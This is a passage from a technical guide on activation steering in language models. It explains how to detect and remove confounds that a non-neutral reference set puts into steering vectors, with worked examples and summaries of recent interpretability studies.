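When the list is unreadable, the engineer can compare steered and unsteered outputs and describe how they differ. It may also help to first split the vector into components and interpret each one, as *Disentangling Steering Vectors* does. For a vector from medical research questions, the components included disease, treatment and "research framing", which is closer to a style than a topic. A second run with a different random seed recovered broadly similar concepts but a different number of components, so such labels are more useful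 as suggestions for further tests than as a full inventory.

### Swapping the reference

The next check is to extract the vector again with several other references that someone might call neutral, such as whitespace, web text and a list of ordinary words, while keeping the target inputs the same. If m is the mean target activation and r₁ and r₂ are the mean activations for two references, then

v₁ − v₂ = (m − r₁) − (m − r₂) = r₂ − r₁

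Subtracting one of the two vectors from the other cancels the target and leaves only what distinguishes the references. Applying the logit lens to this difference may show what that is.

An engineer shouldn't judge the cosine between v₁ and v₂ against the near-zero cosine of random vectors, because v₁ and v₂ both contain m and will be similar even if the references have nothing in common. Suppose that, once the common offset is removed, m is at right angles to both references, which are at right angles to each other and have the same length, |r|. Then

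cosine of v₁ and v₂ = |m|² / (|m|² + |r|²)

If the references are as long as the target, the cosine is 0.5. Even at a cosine of 0.9, the reference contributes a tenth of the vector's squared length, or a component about a third as long as the whole vector.

The engineer should then rescale the vectors to a common length and compare their effects on the same test inputs. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that matching lengths removed much of the difference in steering strength between vectors from different sources. In the same paper, two sets of 80 question pairs with the same labels, correct and wrong, gave different directions because the sets differed in composition, so a label like "wrong answer" doesn't fully specify a reference.

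Behaviours that the vector shouldn't affect are also worth scoring. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) accepts a set of test prompts only if steering a behaviour changes that behaviour's score, and by at least 1.5 times as much as any other behaviour's score. If a politeness vector shortens answers with one reference but not with the others, that reference probably contained long texts.

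Sometimes the engineer can change just one property of the reference. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies vectors meant to improve a model's judgement of whether one sentence follows from another. The target inputs are questions the model answered correctly, and the reference inputs are questions it got wrong. If the errors are mostly on one label, the vector represents a preference for the other label. The paper detects this by trying the vector on a different rule, and suggests balancing the two sets by label. Comparing vectors extracted with and without that balancing would show how much the labels contribute.

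Swapping references, like the split-half check, can't reveal content that all the references share, so at least one alternative should come from a different author or model and have a different format.

### Sorting unrelated texts

An engineer can look for confounds they haven't thought of by running the model on a few hundred texts that are unrelated to the behaviour and vary in topic, length, tone and format. They record the activations at the layer and position used for extraction, project each activation onto the vector, sort the texts by projection, and read those at the two ends. If recipes fall at one end for an honesty vector and legal notices at the other, or if the projection rises steadily with length, the vector contains more than honesty.

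This check can detect a fairly small component. Suppose a unit vector consists of 0.95 of the target direction and 0.31 of a direction for text length. If neutral texts vary with a standard deviation of 1 along the target direction and 10 along the length direction, their projections onto the vector correlate at about 0.96 with the length coordinate, although the vector mostly points towards the target. Strong sorting therefore doesn't show how much harm the component does.

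Almost any vector will sort texts to some extent, because activations cluster by topic. A suitable baseline is the set of vectors from the previous section, made by swapping target and reference in half of the pairs. If these sort the texts as strongly as the vector being tested, the sorting reflects how activations vary in general.

Sorting by length may also come from reading activations at the wrong token. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that reading at a fixed index often captured padding or the token that ends a sequence. Reading at the closing parenthesis of the chosen answer fixed this. Printing the token at the readout position for every text takes a minute and would catch this error.

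An engineer who suspects a confound can hold it constant. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) does this for measures computed from text. It groups the texts by a property such as length or topic, then tests whether a measure still predicts the label within each group. For a steering vector, the engineer can similarly compare the projections of target and reference inputs of similar length. If the vector separates the two sets overall but not among texts of 100 to 120 tokens, it mostly represents length. If the sets have no lengths in common, the comparison is impossible and the reference is badly matched.

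The same paper also trains a classifier on short character sequences and inspects the sequences the classifier relies on most, looking for leftovers such as datelines and markup. An engineer could train a similar classifier to distinguish target texts from reference texts before extracting a steering direction.

Sorting can reveal a confound only if the texts vary in it. For example, if none of the texts contain numbered lists, sorting them can't reveal that a vector responds to such lists. Sorting also doesn't test whether the component changes the model's output.

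### Building a direction for a suspected confound

The most direct way to check for a suspected confound is to extract a direction for it. The engineer builds new contrast pairs that differ in the confound but not in the behaviour, and reads their activations at the same layer and in the same way as for the original pairs. The engineer then measures the cosine similarity between this control direction and the steering vector, and steers with the control direction alone to see whether it produces the behaviour.

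The best example is *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, October 2026), a study that steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered two questionnaires about themselves and played two games, one with cards to flip and one with a balloon to pump. In both games, more flips or pumps bring a higher reward but also a higher risk of loss.

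One vector came from instructions such as to take maximum risks and flip as many cards as possible. Such an instruction asks for risk and for a large number at once. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore built twelve control directions for wording, quantity, answer format and agreement with questionnaire items. The table lists four of them, with their effects when added alone:

| Contrast | What differs | Effect |
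|---|---|---|
| Always turn over many cards, or few cards | Quantity, in the words of the card game | Changed card flips more than the risk instruction did |
| Turning over 12 cards from a deck, or opening 12 boxes from a crate | The game's vocabulary, with the number fixed | No more than random vectors, in both games and both questionnaires |
| A rating question about a tidy desk, or a plain sentence about one | Questionnaire format | No more than random vectors, in both games |
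| Agreeing or disagreeing with items from the personality questionnaire | Agreement with the items | Changed that questionnaire's score more than any of the steering vectors |

Each effect is the difference between adding and subtracting the vector. In the card game, the "many cards" direction had an effect of 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the risk instruction. In the balloon game, the corresponding effects were 1.5 and 0.55. A direction from text that never mentions risk therefore increased the models' risk-taking more than the vector built for that purpose.

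In all four models, the risk instruction's vector was closer to the "many cards" control direction than to the vector from a second risk instruction. Its cosines ranged from 0.24 to 0.45 with the control and from 0.10 to 0.38 with the second risk vector.

To estimate how much of the steering effect came from the controls, Kocielnik and colleagues removed all twelve directions from the vectors and steered again. The vectors from task instructions kept 32% of their effect on the games, with a 95% interval of 18% to 47%. Vectors built from the models' own choices in the games, without any written instruction, kept 74%. Removing only the direction for the game's vocabulary left the effect of the task-instruction vectors intact, so the loss wasn't just due to editing the vectors.

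The 32% depends on how the results are averaged, and a simpler ratio of averages gives 14%. It is also an imperfect measure of how much of the effect comes from real risk-taking, because players in the card game take more risk by turning over more cards. Removing the quantity direction may therefore remove part of the intended behaviour, as Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge. The controls do show that the task-instruction vectors depend heavily on quantity in these games, so the vectors will probably work less well where risk has nothing to do with large numbers.

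The engineer has to think of a confound before building a direction for it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) partly avoids this problem for vectors from classifiers. It collects 50 inputs that the classifier wrongly labels as containing the concept, then trains a second vector on these errors. The second vector represents features that often occur with the concept but aren't part of it. If it closely resembles the original vector, the original probably relies on the same features, although the engineer still has to read the 50 inputs to identify them.

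### Why a low cosine settles little

The risk-taking study also shows why a confound can't be dismissed just because its cosine with a vector is low. In one case, removing control directions shortened a task-instruction vector by only 5% but reduced its effect by 59%. When a vector keeps 95% of its length, the removed component has a cosine of √(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.31, with the original vector. The vectors from the models' own choices had cosines near chance with every control for wording and quantity, but removing all twelve controls still reduced their effect on the games by about a quarter.

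A low cosine between two steering vectors doesn't show that they have different effects either. Wang and colleagues tested this on tasks in which a code name stands for a real thing, such as "City 12345" for London. The obvious steering vector is the average activation on "London" minus the activation on the code name, and it worked well in early layers. Vectors they trained for the same purpose by gradient descent also worked, but had very low cosines with the obvious vector. When the code name stood for a numerical function, a trained vector was no closer to the obvious vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Even five training runs for the same function that differed only in random seed gave vectors with low cosines to one another.

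One explanation is that many directions don't affect the output of later layers. For small α, adding αv to the activation changes the model's output scores by approximately αJv, where the matrix J describes how each score responds to each entry of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, adding v₀ to v doesn't change this effect. Suppose two vectors share a component of length 1 that affects the scores, and each also has a component of length 3 that doesn't. If these longer components are at right angles to each other and to the shared one, the two vectors have the same effect but a cosine similarity of only 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

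Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue from this algebra that a steering vector's behavioural effect can't identify a unique direction. They extracted vectors for five traits in two models, once as a difference in means and once as a principal component. The cosines between the two versions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the steered outputs had similar trait scores. Two vectors that both had little effect would also give similar scores, which weakens this evidence.

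Vectors with similar trait scores can still produce different outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector of the same length to each steering vector and measured how far the next-token scores moved. For formality in Qwen2.5-3B, the original vector moved them by 43.7 and the addition moved them by another 40.9. If the model had ignored the addition, the second number would be close to zero. They point out that replacing the vector with a random one moved the scores further, but that replacement is a step √2 times as long. Length alone would make the addition's effect about 0.71 times the replacement's, and for Qwen it was 0.67 to 0.73 times. Two vectors can therefore be equally good at making text formal but differ in their other effects, where unwanted content from a reference would appear.

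A high cosine isn't conclusive either. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 among vectors that had no effect on Qwen-3.5 9B's behaviour. That paper compares vectors from different layers, which is also risky. Kocielnik and colleagues found that the cosine between versions of the same direction fell from about 0.5 when they were two layers apart to near chance when they were eight apart, so they compared directions only within a layer.

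An engineer can compare the vectors better by adding each one at its own layer and recording the average change in the final layer's activations. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) did this for vectors trained at different layers of a mathematics model. The changes had pairwise cosine similarities of at least 0.75, except for those involving the last layer's vector. This comparison leaves out whatever the later layers discard, but it doesn't replace reading the outputs.

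### Planting a confound

If none of these checks finds anything, either the reference is clean or the checks aren't sensitive enough. To tell these apart, the engineer can add a known confound to the reference, repeat the extraction and see whether the checks detect it. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) did this with a topic in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, and the next section describes their experiment. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* also used planted artefacts to validate its tests.

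A planted confound should resemble one that could plausibly occur, such as a polite closing line at the end of some reference texts. It also helps to vary how many texts contain it. Suppose the clean vector has a length of 4 and the closing line adds a component of length 3, at right angles to that vector, to the activation of every text that has it:

| Share of references with the closing line | Component in the vector | Cosine with the closing-line direction |
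|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.3 | −0.07 |
| 50% | −1.5 | −0.35 |
| 90% | −2.7 | −0.56 |

A control direction might reveal even the smallest dose, since a cosine of −0.07 is more than four standard deviations from chance in a model with 4,096 entries per activation. The logit lens would probably reveal only the largest dose. The engineer should also run both checks on an unaltered reference, because if a check finds a confound there too, it may be giving false alarms.

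Planting takes the most work of the checks because each confound and each dose needs its own extraction. It can also make the checks look better than they are, because a planted confound such as a fixed closing line adds nearly the same component to every text. A natural confound, such as a slightly impatient tone, takes many forms and is harder to isolate.

A check can show only that the confounds it tests for are absent or too small to detect, not that a reference is neutral in general. Kocielnik and colleagues say that even their twelve controls are incomplete, and that any shortcut they missed would make the remaining effect look too large. An engineer who has tested for length, list format and sentiment can claim that the vector has no detectable component from those three, and should state the smallest planted dose that the checks detected.

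## Removing non-neutral content

When a check finds unwanted content in a steering vector, the engineer can remove that content or choose a better reference. Removal is usually quicker because it needs only the vector and an estimate of the unwanted content, but if the estimate is poor, it also removes part of the target behaviour.

### Projecting out one direction

If the unwanted content lies along a direction u of length 1, the engineer can project it out of the steering vector, as Ye and colleagues did with the direction they found just before the behaviour:

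v′ = v − u(u·v)

In the three-coordinate example from the first section, a cheerful reference produced the vector (4, 4, 0), which has equal parts sadness and target behaviour. The true sadness axis is u = (0, 1, 0), so u·v is 4 and v′ is (4, 0, 0), the vector the engineer wanted.

In a real model, the engineer has to estimate u, for example from contrast pairs of sad and neutral texts, and the estimate may contain some of the target behaviour. Take u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which still has a cosine of 0.8 with the sadness axis. Then u·v is 5.6, and

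v′ = (4, 4, 0) − 5.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.64, −0.48, 0)

The vector has lost 84% of its target component, and its sadness component has changed sign, so steering now makes the text more cheerful. Bringing the target component back to 4 takes 6.25 times the strength, which leaves an unwanted sadness component of −3, compared with +4 originally. The cosine with the target axis rises from 0.71 to 0.80, but at the old strength the behaviour would almost vanish.

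Projecting out u removes some of the target if the two directions overlap, even when u is perfectly accurate. A clean vector whose cosine with u is c keeps 1 − c² of its projection onto the target direction, which is 91% when c is 0.3 and 64% when c is 0.6.

Removing several directions one after another can put back what an earlier step removed. Projecting (0, 1, 0) out of (4, 4, 5) gives (4, 0, 5). If the next direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the first, the result is (4, −2.4, 1.8), and the second coordinate is no longer zero. Replacing the directions with perpendicular ones that span the same space, then projecting those out, avoids this and gives (4, 0, 0).

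### Removing what varies in neutral text

Projection needs a direction to remove, and the engineer may not have identified one. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used neutral text to find several at once. They worked at Anthropic and studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. Choose 171 emotion words and have the model write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels each emotion, with 12 stories for each of 100 topics.
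2. Run the model on every story and average its activations over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. Average these activations for each emotion and subtract the grand mean over all the emotions.
4. Run the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and compute the principal components of the activations.
5. Take the leading components until they account for 50% of the variance.
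6. Project those components out of every emotion vector.

The stories cover the same topics for every emotion, so topic should mostly cancel in step 3. Sofroniew and colleagues added the last three steps because confounds unrelated to emotion still affected the readings along the vectors.

Unlike subtracting the grand mean, the projection can remove content that differs between the stories, as long as neutral text also varies in that content. The neutral transcripts contain no emotion, so the differences between them, such as subject, formality and length, should be unrelated to emotion.

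That reasoning can fail in two ways. A direction that separates formal from informal transcripts may also help separate calm from excitement, and projecting it out would weaken both emotion vectors. The method also misses any confound that barely varies in the neutral text. If the stories about panic contain many short, breathless sentences and the transcripts contain none, that style stays in the panic vector.

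Sofroniew and colleagues report that the projection reduced token-to-token fluctuations but that their qualitative findings also held with the raw vectors. They expect that some confounds from the stories remain.

### Replications on open models

Three other groups used the procedure on open-weight models, and each built its own neutral set. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed it most closely, with 205,200 new stories and 500 neutral dialogues written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026) used nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral stories. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather et al., 2026) used existing online comments from a dataset with emotion labels, including 12,810 labeled "neutral".

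| Study | Model | Subtracted first | Raw compared with cleaned vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollowell | Gemma-2-27B | Grand mean of 171 emotions | Slightly better match with human ratings of arousal |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B | Nothing mentioned | No comparison |
| Khan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B and 3B | Mean of the other seven emotions | Much better detection and steering, slightly worse sentiment classifiers |

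On Gemma-2-27B, the projection removed 18% of the variance in the raw vectors. Psychologists often describe emotions by how pleasant they are (valence) and how activated (arousal), and Hollowell tested whether the main directions of variation among the vectors matched human ratings of both. The correlation for arousal was 0.62 with raw vectors and 0.67 with cleaned ones. The gain is small for a sample of 45 emotions, but there is no sign that cleaning discarded useful signal. Hollowell did not steer with the vectors.

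The cleaned vectors still contained much besides emotion. When Hollowell projected 25 million tokens of ordinary text onto them, the token with the highest value was a number, punctuation mark, space or function word for 90 of the 171 emotions. Most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, and a patent for a combustion engine ranked highly for both. Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, so part of this pattern reflects how activations vary in general. The passages around the peaks were usually emotional, which suggests that the vectors are better at locating relevant passages than individual words.

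Van der Ben and colleagues omit the first subtraction, which matters more for steering than for their own analysis. Principal components normally describe variation around a mean, so projecting them out may leave a common offset in every vector. That offset would cancel when they compare the vectors with one another, but an engineer who steered with one of the vectors would add it to the model's activations. The same study shows that cleaning doesn't make up for poorly chosen target text. The correlation with human ratings of arousal reached 0.45 with stories written by Gemma but no more than 0.21 with stories written by Apertus, whichever model processed them.

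Khan and colleagues provide the most informative comparison. They measured how well each vector picked out texts with its emotion, using a score (AUROC) on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over layers and emotions, cleaning raised it from 0.616 to 0.883 on the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 on the larger one. They also built a valence vector, the average of four pleasant emotions minus the average of four unpleasant ones, and added it while the model judged the sentiment of a text. The table gives the shift towards "positive", in units of log-probability, when the added vector was 5% as long as the activation:

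| Model and texts | Raw vector | Cleaned vector | Strongest of 50 random vectors | Vector from sentiment labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, film reviews | 0.101 | 0.799 | 0.219 | 1.185 |
| 3B, film reviews | 0.342 | 1.208 | 0.473 | 2.326 |
| 0.5B, tweets | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.187 | 0.398 |
| 3B, tweets | 0.276 | 1.214 | 0.590 | 1.305 |

Without cleaning, the valence vector did no better than a random direction that happened to perform well. Cleaning improved it enough to do nearly as well on tweets as a vector extracted from sentiment labels.

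This large effect came from removing a single direction. At the layers Khan and colleagues used, one component accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the neutral activations, so any threshold from 30% to 70% would have removed the same one. That component most likely comes from the massive activation at the start of a text, since they averaged over comments of different lengths and included the first token. If so, leaving out that token would have removed most of what the cleaning removed. Sofroniew and colleagues and Hollowell both started at the 50th token, which may be why cleaning made less difference to their results.

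Khan and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict sentiment from a text's projections onto the eight emotion vectors. Cleaning lowered accuracy in all four tests, by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. A classifier can cancel a component that several vectors share by giving their projections opposite weights, so cleaning helps it little. Steering adds the vector as it is, so the shared component stays in unless cleaning removes it. The small losses suggest that the removed direction held a little information about sentiment, but that removing it helped steering far more than it hurt classification.

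### Contrastive covariance steering

Neutral text gives only a guess at which directions are confounds. Xenos and colleagues instead look for confounds in the dataset's other concepts, assuming that a direction in which many of those concepts vary is unlikely to belong to the target concept. Their method, contrastive covariance steering, chooses which directions to keep and discards the rest.

It starts by subtracting the grand mean g from every activation. For a class of texts c and a direction w of length 1, let

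E_c(w) = the average, over the texts in c, of ((h − g)·w)²

This is large if the texts vary widely along w, or if their mean lies far from g along it. The method looks for k perpendicular directions that make the following sum as large as possible:

sum over the k directions of [E_target(w) − r × the average of E_c(w) over the other classes]

The first term rewards directions in which the target stands out, and the second penalises directions in which the other classes also stand out. The number r sets the size of the penalty.

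No training is necessary, because matrix algebra gives the answer directly. Write S_c for the average of (h − g)(h − g)ᵀ over the texts in class c, a square matrix for which wᵀS_c w = E_c(w). Then compute

A = S_target − r × the average of S_c over the other classes

The best directions are the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and the eigenvalue is the factor. With these directions as the columns of a matrix W, and m as the mean activation of the target texts, the steering vector is

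v = WWᵀ(m − g)

An invented case with two coordinates, behaviour and topic, shows how far this goes. The target texts favour one topic, so m − g is (2, 2), and they have a variance of 1 in each coordinate. The other concepts have a mean squared value of 1 for behaviour and 9 for topic, because their texts cover many topics. With k = 1:

| Penalty r | Rows of A | Steering vector | Cosine with the behaviour axis |
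|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | – | (2, 2) | 0.71 |
| 1 | (4, 4) and (4, −4) | (2.41, 1.00) | 0.92 |
| 3 | (2, 4) and (4, −22) | (2.26, 0.37) | 0.99 |

Some of the topic component remains because the target's mean lies partly along it, and a larger penalty removes more. But if the other concepts also had a mean squared value of only 1 for topic, r = 1 would leave the vector at (2, 2), because the method can separate a confound from the target concept only if the other classes vary in it.

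### The planted-topic test

Xenos and colleagues tested their method on a confound they created. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering towards concepts such as fishing or dog training, and sorted the texts into five topic groups by their activations. They then built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group. AxBench scores each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and combines the three scores so that a low score on any of them lowers the total.

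| Steering vector | Score, natural mix | Score, skewed topics | Cosine with the planted topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand mean subtracted | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Known topic direction projected out | – | 0.583 | 0 |

The skew lowered the ordinary grand-mean vector's score by 46%. A cosine of 0.849 means that topic made up about 72% of the vector's squared length. Contrastive covariance steering, which used no topic labels, lost only 12% and closed 86% of the gap to the vector that used them. Subtracting the grand mean would have cancelled a topic that all ten concepts shared, so the skew presumably affected the target concept more than the others.

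This is good evidence that the method can remove a confound nobody has named, but the test favours the method. Xenos and colleagues found the topics by clustering activations, so the planted topic necessarily has a large effect on activations. An impatient tone in some of the texts would probably vary less across the other concepts and be harder to remove. The labelled removal also shows how well plain projection works when u is accurate. The projection discarded most of the vector, and the result still scored slightly above the ordinary vector from the natural mix.

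### Benchmarks, ablations and the number of concepts

In the main experiment, Xenos and colleagues compared their method with six other ways of steering on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They used four tests: AxBench, truthful and informative answers, the Big Five personality traits, and basic emotions. Theirs did best in all 12 combinations. The results for Gemma-2-9B are typical:

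| Method | Truthfulness (0–100) | AxBench (0–2) | Personality (0–100) | Emotion (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference in means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Contrastive covariance, k = 32 and r = 1 | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Contrastive covariance, k and r tuned for each concept | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

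Tuning accounts for part of the method's lead. With fixed settings, it won 10 of 12 comparisons and fell slightly behind a plain difference in means on personality. Xenos and colleagues also chose each steering strength by its score on the test prompts, though they did this for every method. A plain prompt still did better than the method on AxBench for all three models.

In a blind study, 23 people rated 296 answers, and their ratings put the five methods they saw in the same order as the judge model's did. They favoured contrastive covariance steering for expressing the concept, but it scored somewhat lower on fluency and relevance. Over 20-turn conversations on Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80% with contrastive covariance steering, from 36% to 10% with a difference in means, and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt.

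One example shows the kind of content that the projection removed. For a concept about dates in computer code, the top tokens of the difference-in-means vector included "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". After contrastive covariance steering, the top tokens were all pieces of code for handling dates and times.

Xenos and colleagues then tested the projection separately from the grand mean. On AxBench, projecting added 0.28 to 0.36 points to an ordinary difference in means and 0.17 to 0.19 to a grand-mean vector. The full method beat the difference in means by 0.36 to 0.47. If both experiments used the same settings, then by subtraction, changing only the reference to the grand mean added between 0.17 and 0.30, at least about as much as the projection that followed.

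The method needs texts for several concepts. Xenos and colleagues varied the number of other concepts from 0 to 50, always including a set of texts without any concept. Five to ten gave most of the benefit. The score was almost the same at 20 (0.814) as at 10 (0.811), then declined at 50, possibly because a larger pool is more likely to include concepts related to the target. If the target is joy and the pool contains delight and contentment, the method penalizes everything joy has in common with them.

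It also needs enough target texts. With n target texts, S_target can give a positive score to at most n directions. An engineer who has 20 texts and keeps 32 directions chooses at least 12 of them without evidence that the target stands out along them. Xenos and colleagues also warn that the matrices become unreliable when data are very scarce.

### Regression on labelled attributes

If every text has labels for both the confound and the behaviour, the engineer can estimate both effects together. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, did this for two properties that usually coincide: whether a model's answer is correct, and whether the model judges it correct when asked afterwards.

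An invented example shows the problem. Suppose the model endorses 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Let t be the effect of correctness on the activation and j the effect of endorsement. The difference in means between correct and wrong answers is then

(t + 0.9j) − 0.4j = t + 0.5j

If j is four times as long as t, this "correctness" vector contains twice as much endorsement as correctness.

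To separate the two, Lu sorts the answers into four groups and computes the mean activation of each:

| | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A | B |
| Wrong | C | D |

correctness vector = ((A − C) + (B − D))/2

endorsement vector = ((A − B) + (C − D))/2

Each difference in the first formula compares answers with the same endorsement, so endorsement cancels. The two vectors add up to A − D, the comparison an engineer would get from clear-cut examples alone. As a check, Lu also used least-squares regression. With o = 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and s = 1 for endorsed and −1 for rejected, the model is

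activation = constant + o × b₁ + s × b₂ + os × b₃ + error

Here b₁ is the part of the activation that varies with correctness when endorsement is held fixed, and b₃ allows correctness and endorsement to interact. Lu fitted the equation to differences between a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, so the question's content also cancelled out.

The same approach works for a confound such as length. The engineer adds the number of tokens as another term and uses the coefficient of the behaviour as the steering vector. In the simplest case, this subtracts the effect per token multiplied by the difference in average length between the two sets. Projection would instead remove everything along the length direction, including any part of the target that lies along it.

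The difference matters when the directions overlap. Let the behaviour add (4, 0) to an activation, let each unit of the confound add (0.6, 0.8), and let the target texts have 4 units more of the confound than the references:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (4, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) | (6.4, 3.2) |
| Projection | (6.4, 3.2) − 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) | (2.56, −1.92) |
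| Regression | (6.4, 3.2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) | (4, 0) |

Even when the exact direction of the confound is known, projection loses 36% of the target and introduces an error. Regression recovers the right vector because it also uses the amount of the confound in each text. This requires texts in which the behaviour and the confound occur separately. If every target text is long and every reference text is short, for example, regression cannot separate the effect of length from that of the behaviour.

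Lu's results also show that adjustment can fail when such texts exist. The tests used the conflict cases, groups B and C, from questions about mathematics and film actors. In four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each vector was fitted in one domain and used to rank answers in the other. The endorsement vector ranked endorsed answers above rejected ones in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The adjusted correctness vector should have ranked correct answers above wrong ones, but it still tracked the model's opinion instead of the facts, with AUROCs from 0.167 to 0.441, all below chance.

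It mostly failed within a single domain too, so a change of subject can't be the whole explanation. The yes-or-no label may be too coarse. Among the answers the model endorses, it may be more confident of the correct ones, and the label can't adjust for that difference. A numerical confidence label might remove more of it. Alternatively, these models may have no consistent direction for correctness. Lu tested the vectors only as classifiers and did not steer with them, so their effect on the models' answers is unknown.

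Lu also adjusted the projections for answer length and for the probability the model assigned to its own words, and the pattern stayed the same. This kind of adjustment can show whether length explains a vector's scores, but it doesn't help with steering because it leaves the vector unchanged.

### Filtering with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction, or latent, corresponds to something recognisable, such as legal language. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, used one with 131,072 latents to filter the activations before computing a vector:

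1. Convert every target and reference activation into weights on the latents.
2. Average each latent's weight over the targets and over the references.
3. Keep the k latents with the largest absolute difference between the two averages, and set the rest to zero.
4. Convert the result back into activations and add whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce in the first place.
5. Compute the difference in means, or train a linear classifier, on these activations.

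This method reduces scatter but doesn't remove confounds, because step 3 drops the latents that differ least between target and reference, which contribute little to a difference in means anyway. If the references are all about football, the football latents will have some of the largest differences, so the filter will keep them. Step 4 also restores any unwanted content that the autoencoder missed.

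The experiments steered Llama-3.1-8B towards six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. Zhao and colleagues scored each vector by how far it raised the share of 50 prompts with the desired answer. They emphasise the best k for each behaviour, and by that standard filtering improved the difference in means on five of six. Averaging their results over the six behaviours at each k gives a less favourable picture:

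| Method | Unfiltered | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 19.7 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| Linear classifier | 17.3 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 12.3 |

Filtering helped the difference in means at three of the four settings, by 2 to 4 points, and hurt the classifier at all four. With 50 prompts, each answer is worth 2 points, so chance could produce gains this small. When Zhao and colleagues amplified the latents they had dropped, steering mostly got worse. This shows that the dropped latents are harmful in large amounts, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the small amounts in an ordinary vector.

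A better use of the autoencoder may be to inspect the latents with the largest differences and drop those unrelated to the behaviour. This would remove the football latents if the engineer interprets them correctly. Both approaches require an existing autoencoder for the same model and layer.

### Cleaning the vector or replacing the reference

The choice of method depends mostly on what labels and texts the engineer has:

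| Material available | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast pairs for one suspected confound | Project out its direction | Loses any of the target that the direction contains |
| A large set of texts without the behaviour | Project out their leading components | Misses confounds that don't vary in those texts |
| Texts for at least five to ten other concepts in the same format | Contrastive covariance steering | Penalises what related concepts share with the target |
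| A label for the confound on every text, with some texts in every combination | Regression | A coarse label adjusts for only part of the confound |
| A sparse autoencoder for the model and layer | Drop unwanted latents after reading them | Depends on how well the latents separate the concepts |
| The means to write or generate new references | Replace the reference | The new references may bring confounds of their own |

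If the last row applies, it is usually worth trying first. A matched reference cancels content that nobody has identified, whereas every cleaning method needs some evidence of what to remove. Tail subtraction does the same for the end of a prompt. Generating a hundred new references takes little time, and in the experiments of Xenos and colleagues, a better reference improved results about as much as their projection did.

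Some faults in a reference require replacing it rather than cleaning it. If the reference shows nearly as much of the behaviour as the target, cleaning cannot make the wanted component larger relative to the noise. If the behaviour and the confound always occur together, as affection and verse do in the loving texts of Jorgensen and colleagues, the engineer needs texts that have one without the other. If the two activations come from different positions, reading them again at the same position is simpler and safer than trying to project out the mismatch.

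Cleaning makes more sense when the texts can't be replaced. An engineer with transcripts of real complaints can't ask the customers to rewrite them without the anger, and a model's imitations would introduce the model's own style. Cleaning is also useful when the target texts contain a confound that no available reference shares.

The two approaches also work together, as in the emotion vectors and contrastive covariance steering, where projection follows a change of reference. After projecting, the engineer should record how much of the vector's length remains and compare the raw and cleaned vectors at equal length on held-out prompts. A useful control is to project out the same number of directions taken from unrelated contrast pairs. If that changes the steering as much as the real cleaning did, the improvement didn't come from removing the suspected confound.
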